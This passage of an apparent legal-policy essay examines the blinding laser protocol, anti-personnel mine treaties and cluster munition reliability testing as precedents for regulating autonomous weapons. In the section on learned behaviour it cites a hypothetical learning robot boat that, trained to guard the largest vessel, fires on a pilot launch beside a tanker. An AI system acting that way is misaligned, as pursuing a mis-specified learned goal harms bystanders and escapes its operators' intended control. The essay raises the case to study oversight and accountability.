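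Article 4 defines "permanent blindness" as an irreversible loss of sight that is seriously disabling, and sets the threshold at vision below 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from an object to see what a person with normal sight sees from 200. John Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries, told delegates that this was a poor test because it measures how blurred a person's sight is, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina and leaves holes in the field of vision. He suggested judging how disabling the injury was. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell whether anyone had broken the rule, and the final text combines a description with a number. Because the test measures both eyes together, losing sight in one eye probably does not count as permanent blindness.

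The definition also requires that the victim have no prospect of recovery. A writer for Just Security, an online law journal, disputes the ICRC's claim that laser victims cannot recover and warns that medical progress could make a ban on a particular technology obsolete. Protocol IV partly allows for this, because laser weapons might no longer meet the definition if surgeons learned to repair the injuries reliably.

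The rules on using lasers are weaker than those on designing them. An earlier draft would have prohibited soldiers from using any laser to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might then face a war crimes charge. Germany replied that delegates should worry more about the victims. Under the compromise in Article 2, states must take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness whenever their forces use lasers, including by training their troops.

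Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Arkin considers this a loophole. Doswald-Beck replies that a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars, so the injury is direct, not incidental. That is a sensible reading of Article 3, but Article 1 still covers only weapons designed to blind unenhanced eyes. A laser built solely to blind people through binoculars would therefore seem to fall outside the ban, although a reviewer could reject it under the general rule against unnecessary suffering.

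### Three lasers under the protocol

Norinco's ZM-87 laser is the easiest case. The company's sales leaflet said that one of the weapon's major applications was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and another was to damage electronic sensors. According to specifications reproduced by Human Rights Watch, it could injure a human eye at two to three kilometres and dazzle at ten. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's functions, so the ZM-87's use against sensors would not exempt it. A lawyer defending it would have to argue that the injuries in the leaflet were not meant to be permanent, which is hard to believe given the laser's energy.

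A dazzler is a laser meant to impair vision temporarily. The US Air Force's Saber 203 fitted into a grenade launcher and produced a glare like headlights at night. The Air Force said its beam stayed below the safe limit for the eye at 50 to 250 metres. A dazzler that works as intended is outside the ban, because it is not designed to blind permanently. Marshall argued, however, that any laser able to dazzle at its maximum range would permanently blind someone closer. The ICRC thought intentional dazzling virtually impossible in battle, because troops cannot control the distance, the light and the angle.

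Britain's Laser Dazzle Sight, which the navy put on warships in the early 1980s, shows how much a legal review can depend on the way a weapon is described. The British government said it was meant to dazzle attacking pilots temporarily, while Doswald-Beck calls it the only blinding laser that any force had deployed. A reviewer would need measurements of the beam at short range to decide which description is correct.

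Rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target by timing the reflection of a laser pulse, are also outside the ban, although many are powerful enough to blind. Human Rights Watch describes a 19-year-old German civilian watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away. A red flash from the tank caused bleeding in both retinas and left a blind spot. Under the protocol this would count as an incidental effect, but the army would still have to take precautions, such as buying rangefinders with wavelengths that are safer for the eye.

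Soldiers can also aim a rangefinder at someone's eyes. US military medical analysts thought Iraqi tank crews might have done so during the Iran–Iraq war. Such an attack could cause the same injury as a ZM-87, but Article 1 would not apply, because it bans only laser weapons designed to blind. Human Rights Watch accepted that no technical measurement could reliably separate rangefinders from laser weapons, and proposed distinguishing them by function, mission and intent.

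### Compliance without inspectors

The protocol has no verification system. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. Austria proposed requiring states to consult one another about suspected problems, but delegates did not get to that either. A state can therefore make and store blinding lasers without breaking the protocol, as long as it does not use or transfer them.

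The ban's first results went further than its wording required. On 12 October, the day before the protocol's adoption, the Pentagon announced that it had cancelled the LCMS, although it could have defended the system as a weapon against optics. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser from the market. According to the United Nations treaty record for the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998 and has 109 parties.

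In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote that no signatory had ever violated the ban and no state had ever used such lasers in armed conflict. Her account fit the public evidence, but nobody inspects arsenals for these lasers, and a soldier with a retinal burn may not know which device caused it.

Ukraine has since reported possible attacks. *Blinding weapons* (2018), a page on a laser-safety website, describes a Ukrainian border guard who saw a yellow flash through binoculars on 1 October 2018 while watching Russian-backed forces. Doctors diagnosed a laser injury to the retina, and the guard's right eye lost 80 per cent of its function. The border service said it was the seventh time since 2014 that Russian-led forces had used blinding lasers against Ukrainian troops. Even if this claim is true, a breach would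 be hard to prove, because the guard was looking through binoculars and investigators would need to find the laser and learn what its designers intended.

### A precedent for autonomous weapons

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, urged CCW states to ban fully autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers. It defined these as weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The paper argued that Protocol IV had stopped a weapon before it spread, despite disagreement about whether existing law already covered it. It also argued that the protocol had left useful lasers alone, including those armies still used to guide weapons, and that a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise leave self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones untouched.

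Crootof replied that blinding lasers were unusually easy to give up. The article combines two historical studies, one of them Crootof's own, into a list of twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is not very effective, if armies have another way to do the same job, and if they have not yet fielded it. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. States knew what the lasers did and could use dazzlers or ordinary weapons instead.

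Of the twelve factors, Crootof thinks only pressure from civil society favours a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons can react faster than people and work where people could not survive, so an army that gave them up would lose capabilities it could not easily replace. Outsiders would also struggle to detect violations, because they cannot tell from a strike whether a person or a computer chose the target. Crootof had argued earlier that year, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), that nobody had yet produced a coherent legal definition of autonomy in weapons.

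The campaigners and Crootof disagreed partly because they defined autonomous weapons differently. The campaigners said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so states could still ban them in advance, as they had with blinding lasers. Crootof counted any weapon that could independently select and engage targets, and said that armed forces already had some. Under that definition, a ban would require states to give up weapons already in service.

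The campaigners had anticipated some of these objections. They agreed that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof answered that urgency does not make states willing to disarm. That seems right, and the American policy change in 1995 supports it, since Perry gave up a capability that few senior officers wanted.

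The twelve factors are still a rough guide. Crootof counts chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines among the successful bans, although many armies had used both. Violations of Protocol IV, like those of a ban on autonomous weapons, can be hard to detect, because the protocol has no inspectors and depends partly on what designers intended. Crootof supported some new law, and proposed a framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. In a later paper, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic accepted that "no single source constitutes a model response" and drew on several treaties and sets of AI principles.

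### Learned behaviour and the design test

Even if states agreed to a ban on autonomous weapons, they could not simply copy the words "specifically designed" from the 1995 protocol. Engineers choose a laser's wavelength and power, which largely determine what it does to an eye, and an investigator can measure the beam and compare it with the design papers. In a system that learns, engineers choose the training data and how performance is scored, but training produces much of the behaviour, including some that nobody chose.

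The robot boat that learned to guard the largest vessel would pass a test based on design, because its purpose in every document would be to protect a supply ship. If it then fired on a pilot launch beside a tanker, its owners could call the deaths an incidental effect of legitimate use. Adding the phrase "one of their combat functions" to the test would not make the boat fail it, because its designers never intended it to guard tankers.

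Sweden's 1994 draft for the laser protocol came closer to a rule that would suit autonomous weapons. It would have prohibited the use of lasers against people with "the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could cover harmful behaviour that the designers never intended but that operators had come to expect from tests or accidents, though it would not cover a fault that nobody had yet seen.

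Article 2's duty to take precautions is more useful here because it applies to every military laser, whatever its designers intended. But the delegates in Vienna knew how lasers injure the eye, so they could suggest safer rangefinders. The boat's owners would need a precaution that works even if they have not found the fault, such as the direct human control that Buchan proposes.

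## Anti-personnel mines, from technical standards to the Ottawa ban

The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers in 1995 had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, but delegates could not agree on how to do so. They tried again in Geneva and on 3 May 1996 adopted Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which sets technical standards for mines. Nineteen months later, 122 states signed a separate treaty in Ottawa that banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

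An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, comes near it or touches something attached to it, such as a tripwire. Soldiers decide where to lay the mine, but nobody decides to fire it, so it may kill an enemy soldier the next day or a farmer thirty years later.

An army lays mines to stop enemy troops, but a mine explodes under anyone heavy enough. This only partly resembles a specification error, because a mine does not pursue anything and its designers knew how crude its trigger was.

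Legal reviews did little about the problem. Article 36 covers only weapons that are new to a state, and many armies already had mines when the duty took effect. A reviewer assessing a mine's normal or expected use could picture a mapped, fenced minefield in front of a defended position, which might well be lawful. People working in mined countries brought the harm to light. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that six aid, medical and human rights organisations founded the campaign in October 1992, after seeing what mines did to the communities where they worked.

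### A limit on how long mines last

Amended Protocol II allows armies to keep anti-personnel mines but restricts their design and placement. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, every anti-personnel mine must contain enough metal for standard demining equipment to detect. Long-lasting mines must generally stay inside marked and fenced areas that troops monitor. The protocol is stricter about remotely delivered mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter over ground that troops cannot fence.

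Each of these mines needs a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up after a set time, and a backup self-deactivation feature, which makes it stop working when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. The protocol's Technical Annex, reprinted in the booklet *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, sets the required reliability. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with both features combined, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

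If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them arm, up to 1,000 may remain intact after 30 days, and after 120 days up to 10 may still explode when stepped on. If 1,000 do fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable at least 990 of them.

Those 990 mines still contain explosive. A deminer cannot tell by looking which ten mines work, so they have to treat all 1,000 as live, and farmers may have to stay off the land even though the army has complied with the protocol. The limits shorten the danger but do not make the mines any better able to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so they do not protect a civilian who walks into the area in the first days, when all 10,000 mines may be working.

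### Who could check the figures?

The stricter limit allows no more than one mine in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a mine meets it, testers would have to lay about 3,000 and find that none still worked after that time. They could use far fewer by testing the two features separately and multiplying their failure rates, but this is valid only if the features fail independently. If a single electronic fault could disable both, the real failure rate might be much higher than the calculated one. Mines may also behave differently in mud or snow than on a test range, a problem that affects failure rates for cluster submunitions too.

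The protocol does not assign such tests to an outside body. Its parties report each year on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and the UN Office at Geneva collects the reports in its *CCW Amended Protocol II Database*. A government that had never tested its mines properly could still file a report. If another state has doubts, it can ask for consultations, but it cannot send inspectors.

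Some states could also postpone compliance for existing mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. Belarus invoked this option in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl.

The United Nations' official treaty record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists 106 parties, including Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea, none of which has joined the Ottawa ban. In UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the *Landmine Monitor* team reported that Russian forces in Ukraine had posted images online indicating that they used drones to deliver at least four types of anti-personnel mine. Dropping a mine from a drone appears to count as remote delivery, so both limits should apply to these mines. Researchers can use a photograph to identify a mine, but not to determine how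 likely it is to work after 120 days.

### The Ottawa definition

Campaigners wanted a complete ban but could not get one in the CCW, where any state could block it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, got around this veto. In October 1996 he hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa, and closed the conference by inviting governments back in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Governments that supported a ban then negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament bodies, so opponents could not block the text. But the United States, Russia and China never joined.

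The Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, entered into force on 1 March 1999. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The ban covers even mines that always self-destruct, so applying it does not require measuring failure rates.

The Ottawa treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to injure or kill. The definition in Amended Protocol II is nearly the same but uses the phrase "primarily designed". Critics feared that a manufacturer could escape the rules by claiming that a mine had some other main purpose. Austria declared that the word "primarily" was meant only to exclude anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode if someone tampers with the mine. The Ottawa negotiators removed the word and stated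 the exception for those mines explicitly.

This definition is easier to apply than the one in the laser protocol because it depends on what sets the weapon off, which an investigator can often establish by examining the fuze. For example, a soldier can detonate the Russian MOB mine on command, or a victim can set it off through a tripwire or seismic fuze. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines treats only the victim-activated version as prohibited. The ban therefore depends on whether a person decides to fire at the moment of harm, which makes it an obvious comparison for the ICRC's later proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

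Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, even though a bus can set one off as easily as an army lorry. The parties have never settled whether the treaty bans an anti-vehicle mine whose tripwire or sensitive fuze lets a person set it off. Campaigners believe it does, while some governments reply that a mine designed for vehicles falls outside the definition whatever its fuze. The campaigners' reading fits the treaty's purpose better, but the governments can point to the word "designed" in the definition.

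### Deadlines, reports and fact-finding

Each party must destroy its stockpile within four years of joining and clear its mined land within ten, although it can ask the other parties for more time for clearance. It may keep a small number of mines for training and research. It must also report every year on its stocks, minefields and progress.

Governments write these reports themselves too, but fixed deadlines make some failures obvious. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, and both still had mines in 2025. Clearance has also been slow. Of the 32 parties with current clearance deadlines in the 2025 *Landmine Monitor*, 26 had been working towards completion for at least 20 years. Parties can also use the exception for training generously. Finland kept more than 12,000 mines under it, and 62 parties kept at least some.

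A party that suspects another of a breach can request clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it can take the matter to a meeting of the parties, where a majority can send up to nine experts to investigate on site. The accused state must admit them, though it can protect sensitive equipment and sites. As written, these provisions are much stronger than anything in Amended Protocol II or the laser protocol.

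In July 2025, mines near the Cambodian border injured Thai soldiers. Thailand alleged that Cambodian troops had recently laid them, and on 24 July it used the procedure to request clarification through the Secretary-General. Cambodia denied this, said the mines were old and on its own territory, and pointed out that nobody had carried out a credible independent investigation. A British mine expert judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most.

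Thailand received Cambodia's formal reply in October. By then the procedure had led to letters and meetings, but no experts had visited the border, even though the dispute was about the age and position of particular mines, which experts could have examined. The campaign's 2026 report still attributed mine use on that border to "unconfirmed actors", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

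### Monitoring by campaigners

Much of what the public knows about compliance comes from the *Landmine Monitor*, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines set up in June 1998 and publishes every year. Its researchers compare governments' reports with news coverage, official statements, casualty records and, increasingly, soldiers' online posts. The campaign describes the Monitor as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime", and the Monitor does not send researchers into war zones.

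The *Monitor* has an interest in the treaty's success, and governments that support the ban pay for some of its work. But it also publishes findings that are awkward for those governments. It reported signs that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025 while a party to the treaty, but said it could not tell on what scale. It also followed reports that Ukrainian rockets scattered mines in and around Izium in 2022, when Russian forces held the city. Ukraine was still investigating those reports three years later.

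Outside groups can monitor a ban on mines because mines leave physical evidence. Factory markings on mines found in Ukraine showed that Russia had made some of them as recently as 2021. Monitors of a ban on autonomous weapons would have no such evidence and would need access to records that only the armed forces hold.

### Results by 2026

According to Global Rift's account of the 2026 *Landmine Monitor*, 94 states have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two parties have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia in March 2026. These are large achievements, especially the stockpile destruction, because it prevents those mines from ever being laid.

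The casualty figures are much less encouraging. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the demining charity MAG, puts this at 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), an article in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties.

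These totals are a poor measure of the ban on their own because they also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs. About half the casualties were in two countries that have never joined the treaty, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). In Syria, many people were returning to contaminated areas after the fall of the Assad government, so the rise partly reflects explosives left from earlier fighting. But new use of mines is also a serious problem. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020.

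### Five states leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" over new weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had recently joined, and the treaty now has 162 parties.

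The military case for leaving the treaty is that Russia uses mines on a large scale and accepts no ban. Mines can slow an attack and force the enemy to clear a path under fire, which helps a small army with a long border. Ukraine's foreign ministry has argued that Russian mine use creates "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The ministers also wanted an attacker to know that they had the option of using mines.

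But some of these countries' commanders had recently seen little need for anti-personnel mines. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces assessed the question and advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons could do the same job, that the mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to leave. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider the mines critical.

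Governments can reasonably change their minds as a war next door continues, and they may have concluded from Ukraine's experience that mines were more useful than they had thought. But it is hard to judge how far new military evidence drove the decision. In October 2024, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment to the treaty. It finished a review in March 2025 but did not publish it.

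Opponents of withdrawal worry about civilians and the example it sets for other states. The UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and at least 22 parties expressed concern, including Norway, which borders Russia and has not withdrawn. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland already intend to make millions of anti-personnel mines.

### Ukraine's suspension and the American mines

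Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation for the duration of its war with Russia.

Ukraine's lawyers relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. They argued that Ukraine had signed the mine ban relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Russia broke that promise when it invaded. The moral argument is also strong, since Ukraine is fighting for survival under a ban that Russia never joined.

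The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and was plainly written for wartime. It adds that under Article 73 of the Vienna Convention the rule on changed circumstances does not apply during armed conflict. This overstates Article 73, which only leaves open what happens to treaties when hostilities break out. The withdrawal clause is better evidence, because the negotiators considered what should happen if a party was at war and decided that it must stay in the treaty. Ukraine's suspension therefore looks unlawful, but no other party has an effective way to stop it.

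The United States had already made the ban harder to uphold in Ukraine. It had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and in June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to transfer them. It also said that, outside the Korean Peninsula, it would not help anyone do what the treaty forbids. Yet in November and December 2024 the administration announced two transfers of the mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty and therefore barred from acquiring them.

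American officials defended the decision by saying that Russian infantry was advancing on foot and that the mines were battery-powered, so they would become inert within weeks. Amended Protocol II relies on the same reasoning, which has some merit because a mine that stops working is much less dangerous to a returning farmer than one that lasts for decades. But neither announcement disclosed the types or numbers of mines, so outsiders could not compare them with any reliability figures. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, has rejected the idea of "safe" mines altogether.

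### The ban under military pressure

In 2015 Crootof counted anti-personnel mines among the successful bans, and the treaty met several of the listed conditions for success. Armies had other ways to do the same job, as the Latvian commander explained, and campaigners had made the weapon shameful. Five governments still left the treaty once they feared an invasion. If Crootof is right about the military value of autonomous weapons, a ban on them would face even more pressure.

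The withdrawal clause may have hastened the departures. It was meant to stop parties from dropping the ban when they most wanted mines, and it has put Ukraine legally in the wrong. But it also means a government that fears war has to leave while still at peace. Finland's prime minister acknowledged that the country faced no immediate military threat when announcing the decision to leave.

A total ban at least makes a change of policy visible. To withdraw, the five states had to win parliamentary approval, give six months' notice and answer objections from other governments. An army whose mines fell below the standards in Amended Protocol II would not have to tell anyone, and might not even know. All five states are still parties to that protocol, so the 10 per cent and one-in-1,000 limits will apply to any new mines they scatter by artillery or aircraft, but only their own governments will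 check that the mines comply.

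## Cluster munitions and the gap between tests and war

As with mines, governments used their own tests, or the manufacturer's, to judge how reliable their cluster munitions were. But after the 2006 war in Lebanon, a group of deminers and scientists counted how many had failed to explode and compared the result with the test figures.

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, can kill people for years afterwards, so a reviewer needs to know the failure rate.

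A dud is a breakdown, not an alignment failure. But the testers underestimated the number of duds for reasons that also apply to software.

### How the M85 bomblet works

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet because American models such as the M42 and M77 often failed. The M85 has a self-destruct mechanism, and governments widely regarded it as the most reliable bomblet available. It weighs 292 grammes, and the artillery shells that Israel fired into Lebanon carried 49 each.

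*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes how the M85 bomblet's fuze works. King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum a scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Østern an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and bomblets.

The gun crew set a timer so that the shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A small charge then pushes the bomblets out of the back of the spinning shell. The spin throws a locking pin outwards, while a ribbon unfurls in the wind and unscrews the striker. This frees a small slide, which moves sideways and brings the detonator under the striker, arming the bomblet and lighting a slow-burning delay. When the bomblet lands, the striker should hit the detonator. If that fails, the delay should set off the detonator 15 seconds after the delay was lit, usually five to seven seconds after landing.

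This back-up shares some points of failure with the primary system. The self-destruct mechanism works only if the slide has moved all the way, so a bomblet that never arms cannot destroy itself. Both systems also use the same detonator, so both fail if it is faulty. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that could go wrong before either system was ready to work.

### The failure rates from tests

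British artillery fired 2,098 shells containing M85 bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003. Commanders assumed that 0.74 per cent of the bomblets would fail, the rate in the army's acceptance tests, which would have left about 760 duds. Knut Furunes, a bomb disposal expert with the Norwegian forces there, usually found two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which would mean a total of 4,000 to 8,000. His figures were an impression, since nobody had kept systematic records. Human Rights Watch, quoted by King and colleagues, thought that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces into using the weapon less carefully.

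Norway had bought M85s too. In 2004 its government told other CCW states that it would accept a dud rate of no more than 1 per cent, whatever the weather or terrain. The next year the British Army tested its own shells at a Norwegian range, and 2.3 per cent of the bomblets failed. The failure rate for Norway's stock was 2.04 per cent, and the Norwegian defence minister ordered a larger trial.

In autumn 2006 the Norwegian testers fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets and found 104 duds, an average dud rate of 1.11 per cent. The rate was 0.92 per cent with a smaller propellant charge and 1.47 per cent with a larger one. If they had used only the smaller charge, the M85 would have met Norway's standard. Britain's defence ministry also combined unlike results, averaging the 2.3 per cent from its trial with the earlier 0.74 per cent to report 1.9 per cent.

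The manufacturer quoted a much lower figure, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which counted only armed duds. In a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, it compared this with rates of 20 to 40 per cent for American bomblets, which were evidently total failure rates. Norwegian scientists expected unarmed duds to be harmless and tested whether they were. They ran 93 unarmed M85s in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes each to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 exploded.

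### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

The UN-backed mine action centre in southern Lebanon cited Israeli media reports suggesting that Israel had fired about four million bomblets during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. The centre thought about a quarter had failed. Most of the bomblets were older American types without self-destruct mechanisms. Israel did not release the locations or numbers of its M85 strikes, so King and colleagues had to work out both how many M85 bomblets had been fired and how many were duds.

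At four sites, a specially trained clearance team searched the surface, then used detectors to search the top 20 centimetres of soil. They photographed each dud and recorded its position. They also counted duds that the Lebanese army had already removed, if they could establish exactly where these had been. The researchers estimated the number of shells from empty casings, craters and the base parts that fall off when a shell opens, and assumed that each shell had held 49 bomblets.

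They left out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low, because they wanted to measure only the bomblet's reliability. At one site this excluded 43 of the 49 duds. The estimate therefore understates how many duds a farmer might find.

The researchers confirmed 19 places where M85s had landed and studied six in detail. Only three had enough evidence for a firm failure rate: 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. Together these three sites had 42 duds from eight shells, a combined failure rate of 10.7 per cent. Chris Clark, who ran the UN clearance programme in southern Lebanon, gave a lower average of "at least 6 percent" in the news article *Lebanon*.

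An army that fires 100 of these shells scatters 4,900 bomblets. The number of duds it should expect depends heavily on which rate it believes:

| Source of the rate | Failure rate | Duds from 100 shells |
|---|---|---|
| British assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | 36 |
| Norwegian trial, 2006 | 1.11% | 54 |
| British trial in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% | 113 |
| Clark's estimate for Lebanon | At least 6% | At least 294 |
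| King and colleagues' survey in Lebanon | About 10% | 490 |

### How reliable is the 10 per cent estimate?

Eight shells is a small sample, and the researchers had to infer that number. At the first site they found four base parts, but one may have come from a shell that scattered its bomblets elsewhere. They assumed four shells, which gave the lowest rate. With three, it would have been 12.9 per cent.

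A more serious objection is that the researchers could study only sites where someone had reported duds. King and colleagues acknowledge that strikes leaving no duds would not have been on their list. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent and each bomblet failed independently, about 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds. The remaining shells would average about 1.3 duds each, an apparent failure rate of 2.6 per cent. This bias could therefore explain part of the gap, but it could not make a true rate of 1 per cent look like 10. If the true rate were 10 per cent, fewer than one shell in a hundred would leave no duds, and the bias would hardly matter. The bias could matter more if some batches of shells were much worse than others.

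The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990, so they were about twice as old as those in the Norwegian trial. King and colleagues thought age had made little difference, but they noted that burning delays deteriorate faster than other parts. Age, rather than combat, may therefore explain some of the gap. Switzerland also claimed that technical changes made its M85s different from Israel's, but these changes would not have prevented most of the faults the researchers found.

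Another reason for caution is that Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading talks on a ban. But one of the three authors worked for the defence research institute that had earlier defended the Raufoss bullet, and the three published their counts and methods for others to check. At another site, the demining charity MAG estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 per cent after a brief clearance task, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

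The average failure rate for all M85s in Lebanon may well have been below 10 per cent. Even Clark's estimate is more than five times the rate in the Norwegian trial, so the case against the test figures does not depend on the exact rate.

### Why the trials were too optimistic

The Norwegian range was flat and covered with hard gravel, which helps an impact fuze work. Mud, snow or thick vegetation can cushion a bomblet's landing enough that the striker does not set it off. But the ground at the Lebanese sites was mostly hard and stony, so soft soil cannot explain much of the failure rate there. The M85 would probably fail even more often in a muddy field.

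The gravel also meant that the testers learned little about the self-destruct mechanism. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets armed but did not explode on impact, and the mechanism then worked in 26 and failed in nine. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11 per cent. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened normally were armed, so they had failed both to explode on impact and to self-destruct.

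Testers learn whether a back-up works only when the main system fails, so they may have to make the main system fail on purpose. The same applies to an operator's power to stop the robot boat, because exercises in which the boat guards the right ship would not show whether the operator could notice a mistake and react in time.

The propellant charge probably mattered too. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, so the bomblets scrape against one another harder as they leave it. This can bend a fuze and jam its slide. Norwegian testers saw more failures once the spin exceeded about 160 turns per second. Their fastest shells left the barrel at 791 metres per second, whereas the Israeli shell could reach 840, or about 930 from a longer gun. King and colleagues did not know which charge Israel had used in Lebanon, but the trial had not covered the fastest shots the weapon allowed.

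Soldiers in combat also make mistakes that testers have time to prevent, such as dropping a shell, storing it badly or setting its timer wrongly. On a steep hillside, a small error in range can make the shell open too close to the ground. The bomblets may then have too little time to arm, and if released below about 200 metres, they also land faster and at a more slanting angle.

Armies could make trials more realistic, but only to a limited extent. In 1999 Norwegian testers planted spruce trees on the range and found that no bomblets caught in them. In Lebanon many bomblets caught in olive trees, which have very different foliage. In 2006 the testers stopped for a day because the wind interfered with the microphones that recorded explosions, so they gathered no results in strong wind. Leon Springer, a US Army fuze specialist, told an ICRC meeting in 2007 that no test could adequately replace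 actual ageing.

A reviewer who saw only the 1.11 per cent average would have missed all this. A list of the charges, ground conditions and ages tested would have been more useful, because the reviewer could have compared it with the concept of use.

### The 2008 ban and its technical criteria

In February 2007 Norway began treaty talks outside the CCW, much as Canada had done for mines. Britain proposed banning only bomblets without fail-safe mechanisms such as self-destruction, and other governments wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1 per cent. The M85 was their best example of a bomblet the treaty could allow.

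King and colleagues published their study that December. They argued that nobody could reliably check whether a weapon met such a limit in war, and that 1 per cent was too high when armies fired so many bomblets. That rate would still have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says the study informed the final negotiations.

Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, with no failure-rate limit. The United Nations text defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to scatter explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a weapon only if it meets all of these conditions:

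- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 falls far short of these criteria. A shell holds 49 M85s, each weighs less than a third of a kilogram, and none can detect a target. The self-destruct mechanism uses a burning delay rather than electronics.

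An inspector could check most of the list by opening one shell, counting and weighing the submunitions, and examining their fuzes, without firing thousands of bomblets to prove a low failure rate. This makes the rule much easier to apply than the reliability limits for mines in Amended Protocol II.

The exemption mainly covers sensor-fuzed munitions. An artillery shell of this type typically releases two submunitions, which scan the ground as they descend and fire at an object their sensors classify as a vehicle. The negotiators wanted to prevent indiscriminate effects over a wide area and large numbers of duds, and both are much less likely with two submunitions that each attack one object. A failure-rate limit would also have been especially hard to apply to these weapons, because they are too expensive to fire in a large enough trial. A sensor-fuzed weapon with ten or more submunitions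 would still be illegal.

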